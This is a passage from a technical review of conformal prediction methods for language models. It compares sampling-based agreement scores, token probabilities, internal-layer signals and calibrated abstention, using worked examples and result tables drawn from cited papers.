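A small p-value means that a setting with a miss rate above α would rarely produce so few misses. A multiple-testing correction limits the chance of accepting any such setting to δ. The user picks the accepted setting that best balances small sets and few wasted draws. If no setting passes, the method abstains on the whole task.

With n = 100, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a single setting passes with four misses (p = 0.024) but not with five (p = 0.058). Split conformal prediction would allow nine. Testing ten settings and dividing δ equally among them would lower the limit to two misses. To avoid dividing δ, Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to order the promising settings. They then test them in that order on the remaining data, each at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure.

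The stricter test gives a different kind of guarantee:

P( P(C(X) contains a correct answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one is over calibration sets. With split conformal prediction and 100 calibration questions, coverage had a 45% chance of falling below the 90% target. Under this guarantee, that chance is at most δ, which Quach and colleagues set to 5%. The guarantee requires the calibration questions to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

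Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, using the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for TriviaQA. The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping based on the highest or summed quality produced sets that were, averaged over achievable error rates, less than half as large as those from stopping based on the number of draws. On the two tasks with longer texts, stopping based on the number of draws gave sets of similar size, but stopping based on the highest quality made far fewer unnecessary draws.

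### Generative Prediction Sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Prediction Sets, a method that predicts how many draws a new question needs and sets that number before seeing any answer to it.

For each calibration question, they draw up to M answers and record D, the position of the first correct one. If none of the M answers is correct, they set D to M + 1. A predictor trained on separate data estimates f(x), the chance that a single draw for question x is correct. Putting this estimate into the formula for a known p gives a first guess at the number of draws:

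q(x) = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f(x))⌉

The nonconformity score is max(0, D − q(x)), the number of draws by which the guess q(x) falls short of D. The method computes the usual conformal threshold on these scores and adds it to q(x) for every new question. If the total exceeds M, the method abstains.

When α = 0.10, M = 25 and the correction is 2, a question with f(x) = 0.5 has a guess of 4 and gets 4 + 2 = 6 draws. A question with f(x) = 0.1 gets 22 + 2 = 24. When f(x) = 0.05, the guess is 45, which exceeds M, so the method abstains.

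The value M + 1 keeps every score finite without breaking the guarantee. If 25 draws for a new question contain no correct answer, D is 26, and the method abstains whenever the predicted number reaches 26. For at least 90% of questions, the method therefore either returns a set with a correct answer or abstains. The guarantee doesn't limit how often it abstains, so a user has to check the abstention rate separately.

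In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. About 85% of the problems had a correct answer within the first 25 draws, so any method limited to 25 draws has to abstain on some of them if α is below about 0.15. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem until α reached 0.20, and it did not stop abstaining completely until 0.25. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the method's filters, which sometimes discard correct answers. For a given calibration set, the method answers every question if it finds a valid setting and none if it doesn't.

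Generative Prediction Sets can abstain on some questions and answer others. A version whose predictor used only the probability of the prompt abstained about as often as Conformal Language Modeling, with a similar set size and number of draws. A second version, which used internal activations for the prompt, abstained much less often at error rates close to the model's limit. Shahrokhi and colleagues adjusted α to make the two kinds of guarantee comparable.

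Fixing the number in advance lets a system request all the answers in one batch. However, the method returns every answer it draws and does not use agreement among them. If the first five of 24 draws are identical, it still makes the other 19.

### Calibrating the sample size, then the selection

TRON, the method in *Sample then Identify* (2024), first calibrates how many answers to draw, with an error rate α, and then calibrates which of them to keep, with a separate error rate β. It was designed for models that take images as well as text, but it works with any model that can answer the same question repeatedly.

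The simplest way to calibrate a sample size is to use D, the number of draws until the first correct answer, as the nonconformity score. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the user takes the 90th smallest value of D. If that value is 14, the model draws 14 answers to every new question, and on average at least 90% of questions will have a correct answer among their draws. A score based on agreement can then remove the weaker candidates.

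The error rates of sampling and selection add up. If the draws include a correct answer for 90% of questions and the selection keeps one for 90% of those, coverage over all questions is 81%. If both stages had the same error rate, it would need to be about 5% for coverage to reach 90%.

The experiments fixed α at 0.10 and varied β for several models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Miss rates sometimes slightly exceeded the chosen levels, which *Sample then Identify* attributes to the finite number of questions. The paper also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare TRON with the standard score, which is one minus an answer's probability. TRON performed as well as the standard score with 10 samples per question and was more efficient with 20.

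### An entry for everything else

If none of the sampled answers is correct, a set made up of them can't contain the correct answer. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add an entry called "everything else" (EE), which stands for all the answers the model has not given. A set with this entry covers a correct answer that was never sampled, but it tells the user very little. Their method, conformal prediction with a query oracle, is designed to use EE as rarely as possible while meeting the target coverage and keeping the average number of draws within a budget.

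To decide when EE is needed, the method estimates the unseen probability, which is the chance that the model's next answer will be one it has not given yet. If the model gives answer a with probability pₐ, the expected unseen probability after t draws is

θₜ = Σₐ pₐ (1 − pₐ)ᵗ

The Good-Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, replaces this with

θ̂ = N₁ / t

where N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. An answer that appears once was new compared with the other t − 1 draws. The share of such draws therefore indicates how often a fresh draw would be new, and its expected value is exactly θₜ₋₁.

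If ten draws give four answers with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, two answers have appeared only once, so the estimate is 2/10 = 0.2. Ten identical answers give an estimate of 0, and ten different ones give 1. The estimate is crude with few draws. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.9, all ten draws will produce that answer 35% of the time, and the estimate will be 0 even though the unseen answers have a total probability of 0.1. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be noisy with very few draws.

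The nonconformity score of a sampled answer is one minus its estimated probability, and the score of EE is 2 − θ̂. Noorani and colleagues also give a Good-Turing formula for the probability of a sampled answer, (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ / (t Nᵣ), where r is the answer's count and Nᵣ is the number of answers with that count. For counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the formula gives zero for all four answers, because no answer has a count of 6, 4 or 2. In their experiments, they instead scaled the ordinary frequencies so that all the probabilities, including the unseen part, add up to 1. The four answers then have probabilities of 0.40, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08 and scores of 0.60, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.92, while EE has a score of 1.8.

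A sampled answer scores at most 1 and EE scores at least 1, so a prediction set that includes EE also includes every sampled answer. In the example with 99 calibration questions, 12 of them with no correct sample, the 90% threshold was infinite. With EE, those 12 questions get EE's score, which lies between 1 and 2, and the other 87 have scores of at most 1. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is the third smallest of the 12. If the three highest unseen probabilities among the 12 are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the threshold is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The set for a new question then includes EE if the question's estimated unseen probability is at least 0.4. The set for the question with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1 contains its four sampled answers but not EE.

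### When another draw is worth making

The unseen probability also provides a stopping rule. Each draw reduces it by less, on average, than the one before. Noorani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed average budget, the best policy is to keep sampling a question until the expected reduction from another draw is small enough. They estimate the change as

Δ̂ = −2N₂ / t²

where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. With ten draws and counts of 5, 3 and 2, the estimate is −0.02, so one more draw should lower the unseen probability by about two percentage points. The user chooses a cut-off on part of the calibration data so that the average number of draws stays within budget, and calibrates the conformal threshold on the rest.

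The printed algorithm stops sampling when Δ̂ is at or below the cut-off, but it should stop when Δ̂ is at or above it, because Δ̂ is negative and approaches zero as the gains shrink. The corrected rule also needs a minimum number of draws. After one draw, no answer can have appeared twice, so Δ̂ is 0 and the rule would stop sampling immediately.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: naming shapes from drawing commands, GSM8K, and reasoning about dates. They used 250 to 300 questions per task, split them in half for calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The comparison includes Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen. Neither has an EE entry, so they added one to each and matched the average number of draws. The last column of the table subtracts the share of sets with EE from the coverage, because every set with EE counts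 as covering the correct answer.

| Task and target coverage | Method | Coverage | Sets with EE | Covered without EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | Conformal Language Modeling | 58% | 40% | 18% |
| Shapes, 60% | SCOPE-Gen | 68% | 38% | 30% |
| Shapes, 60% | Query oracle | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| GSM8K, 95% | Conformal Language Modeling | 93% | 70% | 23% |
| GSM8K, 95% | SCOPE-Gen | 93% | 61% | 32% |
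| GSM8K, 95% | Query oracle | 95% | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | Conformal Language Modeling | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Dates, 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| Dates, 70% | Query oracle | 71% | 25% | 46% |

The query oracle used EE least often on every task. Its advantage is large for shapes and GSM8K. For dates, its advantage over Conformal Language Modeling is 7 percentage points, with standard deviations across splits of 8 and 11 points, so it could easily be smaller or larger on other data. The comparison also favours the query oracle because it was designed around EE, while the other two methods had no rule for using EE sparingly. In a separate test, Noorani and colleagues added the stopping rule and then the new score to a simple baseline with a fixed number of draws, and each addition reduced the use of EE.

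### Unseen probability and missing correct answers

The unseen probability is the probability that the model's next answer will be new, which differs from the probability that the correct answer is missing from the samples. If a model answers "Sydney" 20 times out of 20 when asked for the capital of Australia, the Good-Turing estimate is 0, but the correct answer is missing. Conversely, if the model answers "Canberra" five times out of ten and the other five answers are all different, the estimate is 0.5, although the correct answer is already in the sample.

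The two probabilities are equal only if the model's answers follow the same distribution as the correct ones. Noorani and colleagues assume this when they derive the best stopping rule and the best score. For a question with a single correct answer, the assumption means the model is always right. Their coverage theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, because the calibration uses reference answers.

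Calibration corrects for the difference on average, but not for each question. A calibration question with 20 identical wrong answers gives EE a score of 2, the worst possible. If such questions make up clearly more than a share α of the calibration set, the threshold rises to 2 and every new question's prediction set includes EE. If they are rarer, the threshold can stay below 2, and new questions of this kind get a set containing only the repeated wrong answer. The estimate can therefore flag questions where the model is still producing new answers, but not questions where it repeats one mistake.

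### Early stopping and exchangeability

In the coverage proof, each question, its reference answer and its K samples formed one unit, but K can vary between units. Mouzouni shows that the scores stay exchangeable if the decision to stop depends only on the question and the answers drawn so far. The stopping rule is then part of the random sampling procedure, which is the same for calibration questions and new ones, as the proof requires.

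A rule that uses the reference answer breaks this symmetry because new questions have none. Suppose a user kept sampling answers to each calibration question until the correct answer was the most frequent. Every correct answer would have rank 1, so the threshold would be 1 at any target. On new questions, the set would contain only the most frequent answer, however often that was wrong.

Generative Prediction Sets uses the reference answers to find D, but it uses D only to compute the calibration scores, which depend on the reference answers in every conformal method. The number of draws for a new question depends only on the question and the calibrated correction, so exchangeability holds. As with the other sampling settings, the user has to apply the same stopping rule during calibration and for new questions.

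Mouzouni's own rule stops sampling when the most frequent answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. With a maximum of 20 draws, GPT-4.1 averaged 9.7 to 11.1 draws per question across the five benchmarks, 45% to 52% fewer than the maximum. Coverage stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the main results, and set sizes were nearly the same.

Early stopping saved almost nothing compared with drawing ten answers to every question, the fixed number used for the main results. The estimated cost for GPT-4.1 fell by only a quarter, from $168 to $125, though Mouzouni reports a saving of half for GPT-4.1-mini.

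The printed rule can't have produced these averages. It stops after k draws if the difference between the top two frequencies exceeds

√(2 ln(2|C|k² / δ) / k)

where |C| is the number of possible answers and δ, set to 0.05, is the accepted chance of stopping on the wrong leader. After 19 draws the bound is just above 1 even if |C| is 1, and a difference between two frequencies can't exceed 1. The rule as printed would therefore never stop before the 20th draw, so the experiments must have used a looser one.

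### Certifying the majority answer

The Martingale Majority Certificate, from *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025), also stops sampling when the leading answer is clearly ahead, but its guarantee needs no calibration questions. With probability at least 1 − ε, the majority answer when sampling stops is the model's most probable answer. After each draw, the rule tests the leader against the runner-up and, separately, against all the remaining answers combined. The error limit accounts for this repeated testing, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of draws in advance.

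If the two most probable answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected number of draws is roughly

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

For ε = 0.10, this is about 7 draws when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, 46 when they are 0.6 and 0.3, and more than 400 when they are 0.5 and 0.4. The second test can require even more draws. If the leader has a probability of 0.3, the runner-up has 0.2, and many rare answers share the other 0.5, the leader is the most probable answer but will not stay ahead of the rest combined. The rule would then usually use its whole budget without issuing a certificate.

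The certificate applies to each question separately, whereas conformal coverage is an average over questions. But the certificate concerns only the model's distribution of answers, not whether they are correct. If the model gives a wrong answer to a question with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1, the rule will typically certify the wrong answer after about seven draws. A conformal threshold reflects how often this happens because it is calibrated on questions with reference answers. Since the certificate never uses a reference answer, it can determine when to stop sampling while a conformal threshold determines which answers to keep.

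Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also found that the leading answer's advantage, relative to the noise in the votes, tended to be smaller on the harder problems of MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They then trained models, without using reference answers, to put more probability on the answer each model already favoured, which reduced the number of draws needed for a certificate. When the favoured answer is wrong, this training makes the correct answer rarer, so the coverage attainable with a fixed number of draws can fall.

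## How agreement compares with token probabilities and internal signals

Any fixed score reaches the target coverage if the conformal assumptions hold, so researchers can't use coverage to choose the best one. They instead compare prediction set size, AUROC, and the amount of computation each score requires.

Set sizes are only comparable at equal coverage. Azizi reports average set size and coverage for a simple agreement score and for semantic entropy, using Qwen3-8B and a 90% target. On TriviaQA, the agreement score's sets averaged 1.02 answers and covered 77.8% of the questions, while semantic entropy's averaged 1.84 and covered 81.1%, so those figures alone don't show which is better. On OpenNQ, another set of factual questions, both covered 70.0%, and the agreement score had smaller sets, averaging 1.00 answers against 1.20. On AmbigInst, both covered 93.5%, and semantic entropy had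 slightly smaller sets, averaging 1.00 against 1.05.

### LofreeCP and ConU

The first comparisons date from 2024. Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP, which adds entropy and similarity terms to an answer's frequency, against methods that use token probabilities. These included split conformal prediction, with one minus the answer's probability as the score, and Conformal Language Modeling, which samples answers until it meets a calibrated stopping rule. The table shows average set sizes for Llama-2-13B. Coverage was within two percentage points of the target in every case.

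| Dataset and error rate | LofreeCP | One minus probability | Conformal Language Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| TriviaQA, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| WebQuestions, 0.35 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions, 0.40 | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions, 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

LofreeCP had the smallest sets in every row except WebQuestions at 0.35. An average below 1 means some sets are empty. At an error rate of 0.40 on TriviaQA, LofreeCP returned no answer for at least a quarter of the questions.

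These results don't show that frequency beats probability, because Su and colleagues tuned the weights of LofreeCP's two extra terms, and frequency alone gave larger sets. A token-probability score with the same two terms might have done as well. In a cleaner comparison among the paper's baselines, Su and colleagues returned the same number of top answers to every question, ranked by either frequency or probability. The next table gives the coverage of the two rankings where their set sizes were nearly equal.

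| Dataset | Average set size | Coverage, ranked by frequency | Coverage, ranked by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 66.5% | 62.4% |
| TriviaQA | 1.90 | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| WebQuestions | 1.97 | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| WebQuestions | 2.91 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| WebQuestions | about 3.8 | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| WebQuestions | about 6.2 | 65.1% | 66.4% |

Frequency did better when the sets held one or two answers, and probability did slightly better when they held more. This is probably because answers further down the list occur only once or twice among the samples, so their frequencies tie even though their probabilities differ. That would also explain LofreeCP's loss on WebQuestions at 0.35, where the sets had to include many rare answers to reach the target. The differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

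Su and colleagues also grouped the sets by size and recorded the lowest coverage in any group. On WebQuestions at 0.35, the lowest coverage was 61.1% for LofreeCP and 50.5% for Conformal Language Modeling. LofreeCP's sets were larger, but their coverage varied less with set size.

In ConU, Wang and colleagues compared AUROCs instead. They tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA, CoQA and two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. ConU measures the uncertainty of each question by the score of the most frequent answer. The table compares this measure's average AUROC with those of three others: one built from the similarities between all pairs of samples, a plain count of the answer groups, and semantic entropy with token probabilities.

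| Dataset | ConU | Pairwise similarity | Number of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.822 | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.769 |
| CoQA | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| MedQA | 0.652 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| MedMCQA | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.650 | 0.558 |

ConU clearly outperforms semantic entropy on three of the four datasets, but its lead over pairwise similarity is small, and on CoQA it was marginally behind. Even counting the groups did better than semantic entropy, which is further evidence that weighting the groups by token probability adds little. All four measures use several sampled answers, so the table compares ways of using samples and doesn't test whether sampling itself helps.

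The correctness test may have favoured ConU, because it used a similarity model, DistilRoBERTa, from the same family as the one in ConU's own score. Any quirks the two models share would affect both the score and the labels. The AUROC figures also use only one number per question, so they don't measure how the score orders the answers within a question, which also affects the prediction set.

### Frequency entropy on multiple-choice questions

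Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared two measures that differ much less. Both are the entropy over the answer options, but one is computed from the model's token probabilities and the other from the answer frequencies in 20 samples. Yang and Liu tested how well each entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones in six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

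| Dataset | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

Yang and Liu present this result as favoring frequencies in their abstract, but call the two measures essentially equivalent in their discussion. The second description fits better, because the largest average difference is 0.012 and the difference on MedQA favors the other measure. For Llama-3.2-1B, neither entropy measure was much better than guessing on any of the four datasets.

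We should expect near-equality because each answer was a single token sampled at a temperature of 1, so an option's expected frequency is its token probability. Twenty samples estimate a probability of 0.5 only to within about 22 percentage points (at 95% confidence), and this noise adds no information about correctness. The small advantage of frequencies may come from how Yang and Liu labeled the questions. They counted a question as correct if the most frequent sampled answer was correct, so the frequency entropy and the label came from the same 20 draws.

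The experiment suggests that when token probabilities are hidden, answer frequencies can replace them for multiple-choice questions with almost no loss in AUROC. Yang and Liu did not compare the sizes of the prediction sets that the two versions produce.

Closed models provide token probabilities for multiple-choice questions more often than the term "closed model" suggests. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, had closed GPT models answer with a single token and computed conformal scores from the top log-probabilities that the API returned. But an API that lists only the most probable tokens may omit one of the answer options, and the user then has to fill in a value for it.

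Access to token probabilities doesn't guarantee small prediction sets. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities on MMLU, with 200 calibration and 300 test questions. Coverage was consistent with the target at every error rate tested, but the sets contained on average 3.23 to 3.94 of the four options. Choosing options at random would reach 90% coverage with an average of 3.6 options per set. The model answered 76.5% of the calibration questions correctly, so probabilities that ranked the options usefully should have produced much smaller sets.

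A poor score explains the large sets better than the paper's interpretation, which is that the model is genuinely uncertain. There may also be a problem with the data, because the paper gives a mean confidence of 0.804 and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.539. With an accuracy of 0.765, that gap can be at most about 0.43 under its usual definition.

### Signals from inside the model

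A model's internal computation might distinguish between questions with identical answer counts, such as the 700 questions in the earlier example whose samples all split 9 to 1.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (April 2026) adds such information. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the method applies the model's output step to each layer in turn, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability for every token of a sampled answer at every layer. The method does this once with the question and once without it. For a sampled answer y with T tokens, the quantities at layer ℓ are

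H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_ℓ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y | no question) − H_ℓ(y | x)

I_ℓ is positive if the question makes the answer more probable at that layer. Adding it up over the layers gives the layer-wise information of the answer. The method rescales these sums so that the lowest among a question's samples becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and averages them within each answer group. The nonconformity score is then

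s(x, y) = 1 − ½ × (average rescaled information of y's group) − ½ × (frequency of y)

In the ten-sample example, A had five samples, B three and C two, and B was correct. If their average information were 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, the scores would be 0.55 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.80 for C. B would then have the lowest score and rank ahead of A, the most common answer.

With this rescaling, the formula, taken literally, treats 20 matching answers out of 20 on a multiple-choice question as much weaker support than 19 out of 20. Each sampled answer is a single token, so samples that pick the same option have identical information. If all 20 agree, the highest and lowest values are equal, so the rescaled value is 0 and the answer scores 0.5. If one sample differs and has less information, the other 19 have a rescaled value of 1 and their answer scores 0.025. The formula would also make many questions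 tie at 0.5, which may be why the miss rate on MMLU-Pro averaged only 23.7% when the target was 30%.

The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 10, 20 or 50 samples per question depending on the dataset. The main baseline was SConU-Pro, a variant of SConU. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed SConU from ConU by adding significance tests that filter out questions with unusual uncertainty. *Beyond Surface Statistics* states that it kept the sampled answers and the conformal procedure fixed and changed only the uncertainty signal.

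The table shows miss rates and average set sizes. The cross-domain figures are averages over all five models, with calibration questions from one MMLU-Pro subject and test questions from another. The other rows are for Qwen-2.5-7B at a target error rate of 0.30.

| Test | Miss rate, SConU-Pro | Miss rate, layer-wise | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, across subjects | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |
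| TriviaQA | 21.5% | 19.2% | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| CoQA | 22.3% | 22.6% | 2.42 | 2.09 |
| MedMCQA | 23.2% | 22.6% | 1.70 | 1.63 |

Across subjects, the layer-wise score reduced set sizes by 17% and missed fewer correct answers. All five models improved on both measures. On MedMCQA, where calibration and test questions came from the same source, the reduction was only about 4%. Llama-3.1-8B showed nearly the same pattern on TriviaQA, CoQA and MedMCQA. Semantic entropy did worse than SConU-Pro on both free-text datasets, with sets of 2.46 answers on TriviaQA and 2.58 on CoQA for Qwen-2.5-7B.

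It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the internal signal. Half of the layer-wise score is answer frequency, and the reported comparisons don't test frequency alone under the same procedure. SConU-Pro can't serve as that test because its uncertainty measure differs in other ways. The averages also don't show whether the signal helps when a model repeats one wrong answer. Such an answer might be strongly tied to the question at every layer, which would make the layer-wise information high too.

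### Averages across studies

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a survey by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, appears to favour agreement more broadly. It reviews 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models up to early 2026 and compares the published results of 30 methods. The manuscript is marked "Article submitted to journal", so its figures may change in peer review.

Ashby and colleagues found that methods without access to token probabilities had a lower average coverage error and smaller sets than methods with access, though they exceeded the target slightly more. The researchers had expected access to help, because probabilities give a more direct view of the model's confidence. The methods without access include frequency scores like LofreeCP and ConU, but also methods that reword the prompt or use entailment.

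Coverage error is the distance between observed and target coverage. With a target of 90%, coverages of 88% and 93% have errors of 2 and 3 points, or 2.5 on average. Counting shortfalls double raises the average to 3.5. Neither version is a good measure of a score's quality, because large shortfalls have other causes, such as questions with no correct sample or calibration questions that differ from the test questions. Coverage above the target often comes from ties, which may explain why the methods without token probabilities exceeded the target by more.

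Ashby and colleagues suggest that token probabilities are poorly calibrated and that agreement follows meaning more closely. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration enlarges prediction sets only if the probabilities also rank answers wrongly, within a question or between questions.

The sets could also differ in size even if the scores did not differ. Suppose researchers test each type of method four times, and token probabilities give the smaller sets on both easy and hard questions.

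| | Set size, easy questions | Set size, hard questions | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1 easy, 3 hard | 2.55 |
| Agreement | 1.3 | 3.2 | 3 easy, 1 hard | 1.78 |

Agreement has the smaller average only because researchers tested it mostly on easy questions. A stronger model, a more lenient correctness test or more samples can also shift an average. Ashby and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the datasets and target coverage levels. They acknowledge that the studies still differ in models, data splits, temperatures, calibration set sizes and evaluation rules, and describe their performance tables as only a guide.

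On TriviaQA at 90% coverage, COPU had the smallest sets and ConU the second smallest, but these results depend on how each method handles questions with no correct sample. COPU, which uses token probabilities, adds the correct answer to the candidates if it is missing from the samples. A user can't do this for a new question. ConU calibrates only on questions with at least one correct sample, which lowers its threshold and tends to make its sets smaller. Neither method's coverage figure is equivalent to one that counts every question.

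Sorting studies by the wording of their abstracts can also put them in the wrong group. The abstract of *TECP* (2025) describes a "logit-free" method that outperformed earlier methods based on self-consistency, with six models on CoQA and TriviaQA. Logits are the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. But TECP's score is an entropy over tokens, and computing it requires their log-probabilities, so the method belongs with those that use token probabilities.

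To isolate the effect of the score, an experiment has to keep the model, questions, sampled answers, grouping rule and correctness test the same. Su and colleagues' comparison of two rankings and Yang and Liu's comparison of two entropies come closest to this, and both show small differences. There is also little evidence for the strongest systems. In the survey's count, 81% of the models tested were open, and none of the 224 distinct models came from Anthropic.

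### Probabilities of wording

For free text, token probabilities give the probability of a single string. In the earlier example of a correct answer with three wordings, the most likely wording had a probability of 0.25 and the wrong answer had 0.40, so a score of one minus the string's probability would rank the wrong answer first. Adding the probabilities within each answer group, as semantic entropy does, would correct the order, but that again requires several samples and a grouping rule.

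An answer's probability also falls as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twelve-token answer has a probability of 0.28. A complete sentence therefore looks less certain than a bare name. Averaging the log-probabilities per token removes this effect, but the result still depends on the choice of words.

Token probabilities have a different problem when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the earlier cyclist example, the model's greedy chain of reasoning wrongly arrived at 40 miles. By the last step, the model can be almost certain of the tokens of "40" despite earlier mistakes, because their probability measures how well the answer fits that chain. The fraction of independently sampled chains that end in 40 estimates how often the model reaches that answer, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

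### The cost of several answers per question

An agreement score requires K(n + m) generated answers for n calibration questions and m new questions, with K answers to each. With 500 calibration questions, 10,000 new ones and K = 20, that is 210,000 answers. A method that needs only one answer per question would generate 10,500. It may use more than one-twentieth of the compute, because a system that samples several answers can process each question once and reuse that work for all of them.

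For multiple-choice questions with a one-token answer, sampling repeatedly adds very little if the token probabilities are available. One call returns the probability of each option, which 20 samples would only estimate with noise. Agreement is more useful when the interface returns only text, or when the model reasons before it answers.

For free text, methods based on token probabilities, such as Conformal Language Modeling and semantic entropy, also have to generate several answers per question. Once a system has those answers, it only has to group them to compute frequencies. The layer-wise score takes more computation because the model has to process every sampled answer again without the question. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, so it can't be used with models available only through a text interface.

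## Using agreement to decide whether to answer

A prediction set leaves the user to choose between several answers, but many systems have to give one answer or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Such a system can use agreement to decide which to do. It samples several answers and gives the most frequent one if that answer's agreement is at least a threshold λ. Otherwise it abstains.

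Suppose a user draws ten answers to each of 99 calibration questions, checks whether the most frequent answer to each is correct, and counts the outcomes that four agreement thresholds would have produced.

| Lowest agreement accepted | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Wrong, share of all 99 | Wrong, share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 3 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
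| 0.7 | 70 | 9 | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| any | 99 | 25 | 25.3% | 25.3% |

The joint error is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Dividing it by the share of questions answered gives the selective error, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. If 10% of all questions get a wrong answer and half get no answer, the selective error is 20%.

Joint error can fall without the answers getting better. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and abstains on a random half of them, its joint error is 10%, but 20% of the answers it gives are still wrong. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that selective error is more useful because a user can always see whether the system has answered. Joint error matters more to an operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers sent out, however many questions the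 system declines.

### Conformal abstention

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the threshold so that the joint error stays below a target α. In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro gave one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. The system returned the temperature-0 answer or abstained, depending on how many of the other ten matched it.

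They counted matches in two ways. For the match count, they gave Gemini Pro the question and a pair of answers, had it rate the answers' similarity from 0 to 10, and counted a rating above a fixed cut-off as a match. For the expected match count, they put all ten alternatives in one prompt and asked it how many meant the same as the main answer. The score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The second method takes one call instead of ten and produces fractional scores, but it requires token probabilities.

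The loss for a question is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Conformal risk control, the extension of conformal prediction that bounds an expected loss, then picks the smallest λ for which

(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where W(λ) is the number of calibration questions that get a wrong answer at threshold λ. With 99 questions and α = 0.10, W can be at most 9, so the user in the example would accept an agreement of 0.7 or more.

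The proof resembles the one for coverage.

1. Suppose the user also knew the correct answer to the new question. Let λ* be the smallest threshold at which at most a share α of all n + 1 questions get a wrong answer. This choice treats the questions alike, so by exchangeability the new question gets a wrong answer at λ* with probability at most α.
2. The actual rule doesn't know whether the new answer is wrong, so it adds 1 to the count as if it were. Its threshold is therefore at least λ*.
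3. Raising a threshold can only withhold answers. The probability of a wrong answer at the actual threshold is therefore also at most α.

The guarantee concerns correctness and bounds the joint error, averaged over calibration sets. With very small calibration sets, it can hold only if the system abstains on every question. For example, with 15 calibration questions, the left-hand side is at least 1/16, or 6.25%, which already exceeds α = 0.05.

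### How often the system abstained

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them that day. TriviaQA answers are short, while Gemini Pro's answers to the puzzles were often long. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets (800 and 3,200 questions) and includes a baseline that uses the log-probability of the answer instead of agreement. The last column is the joint error divided by the share of questions answered.

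| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error | Unanswered | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
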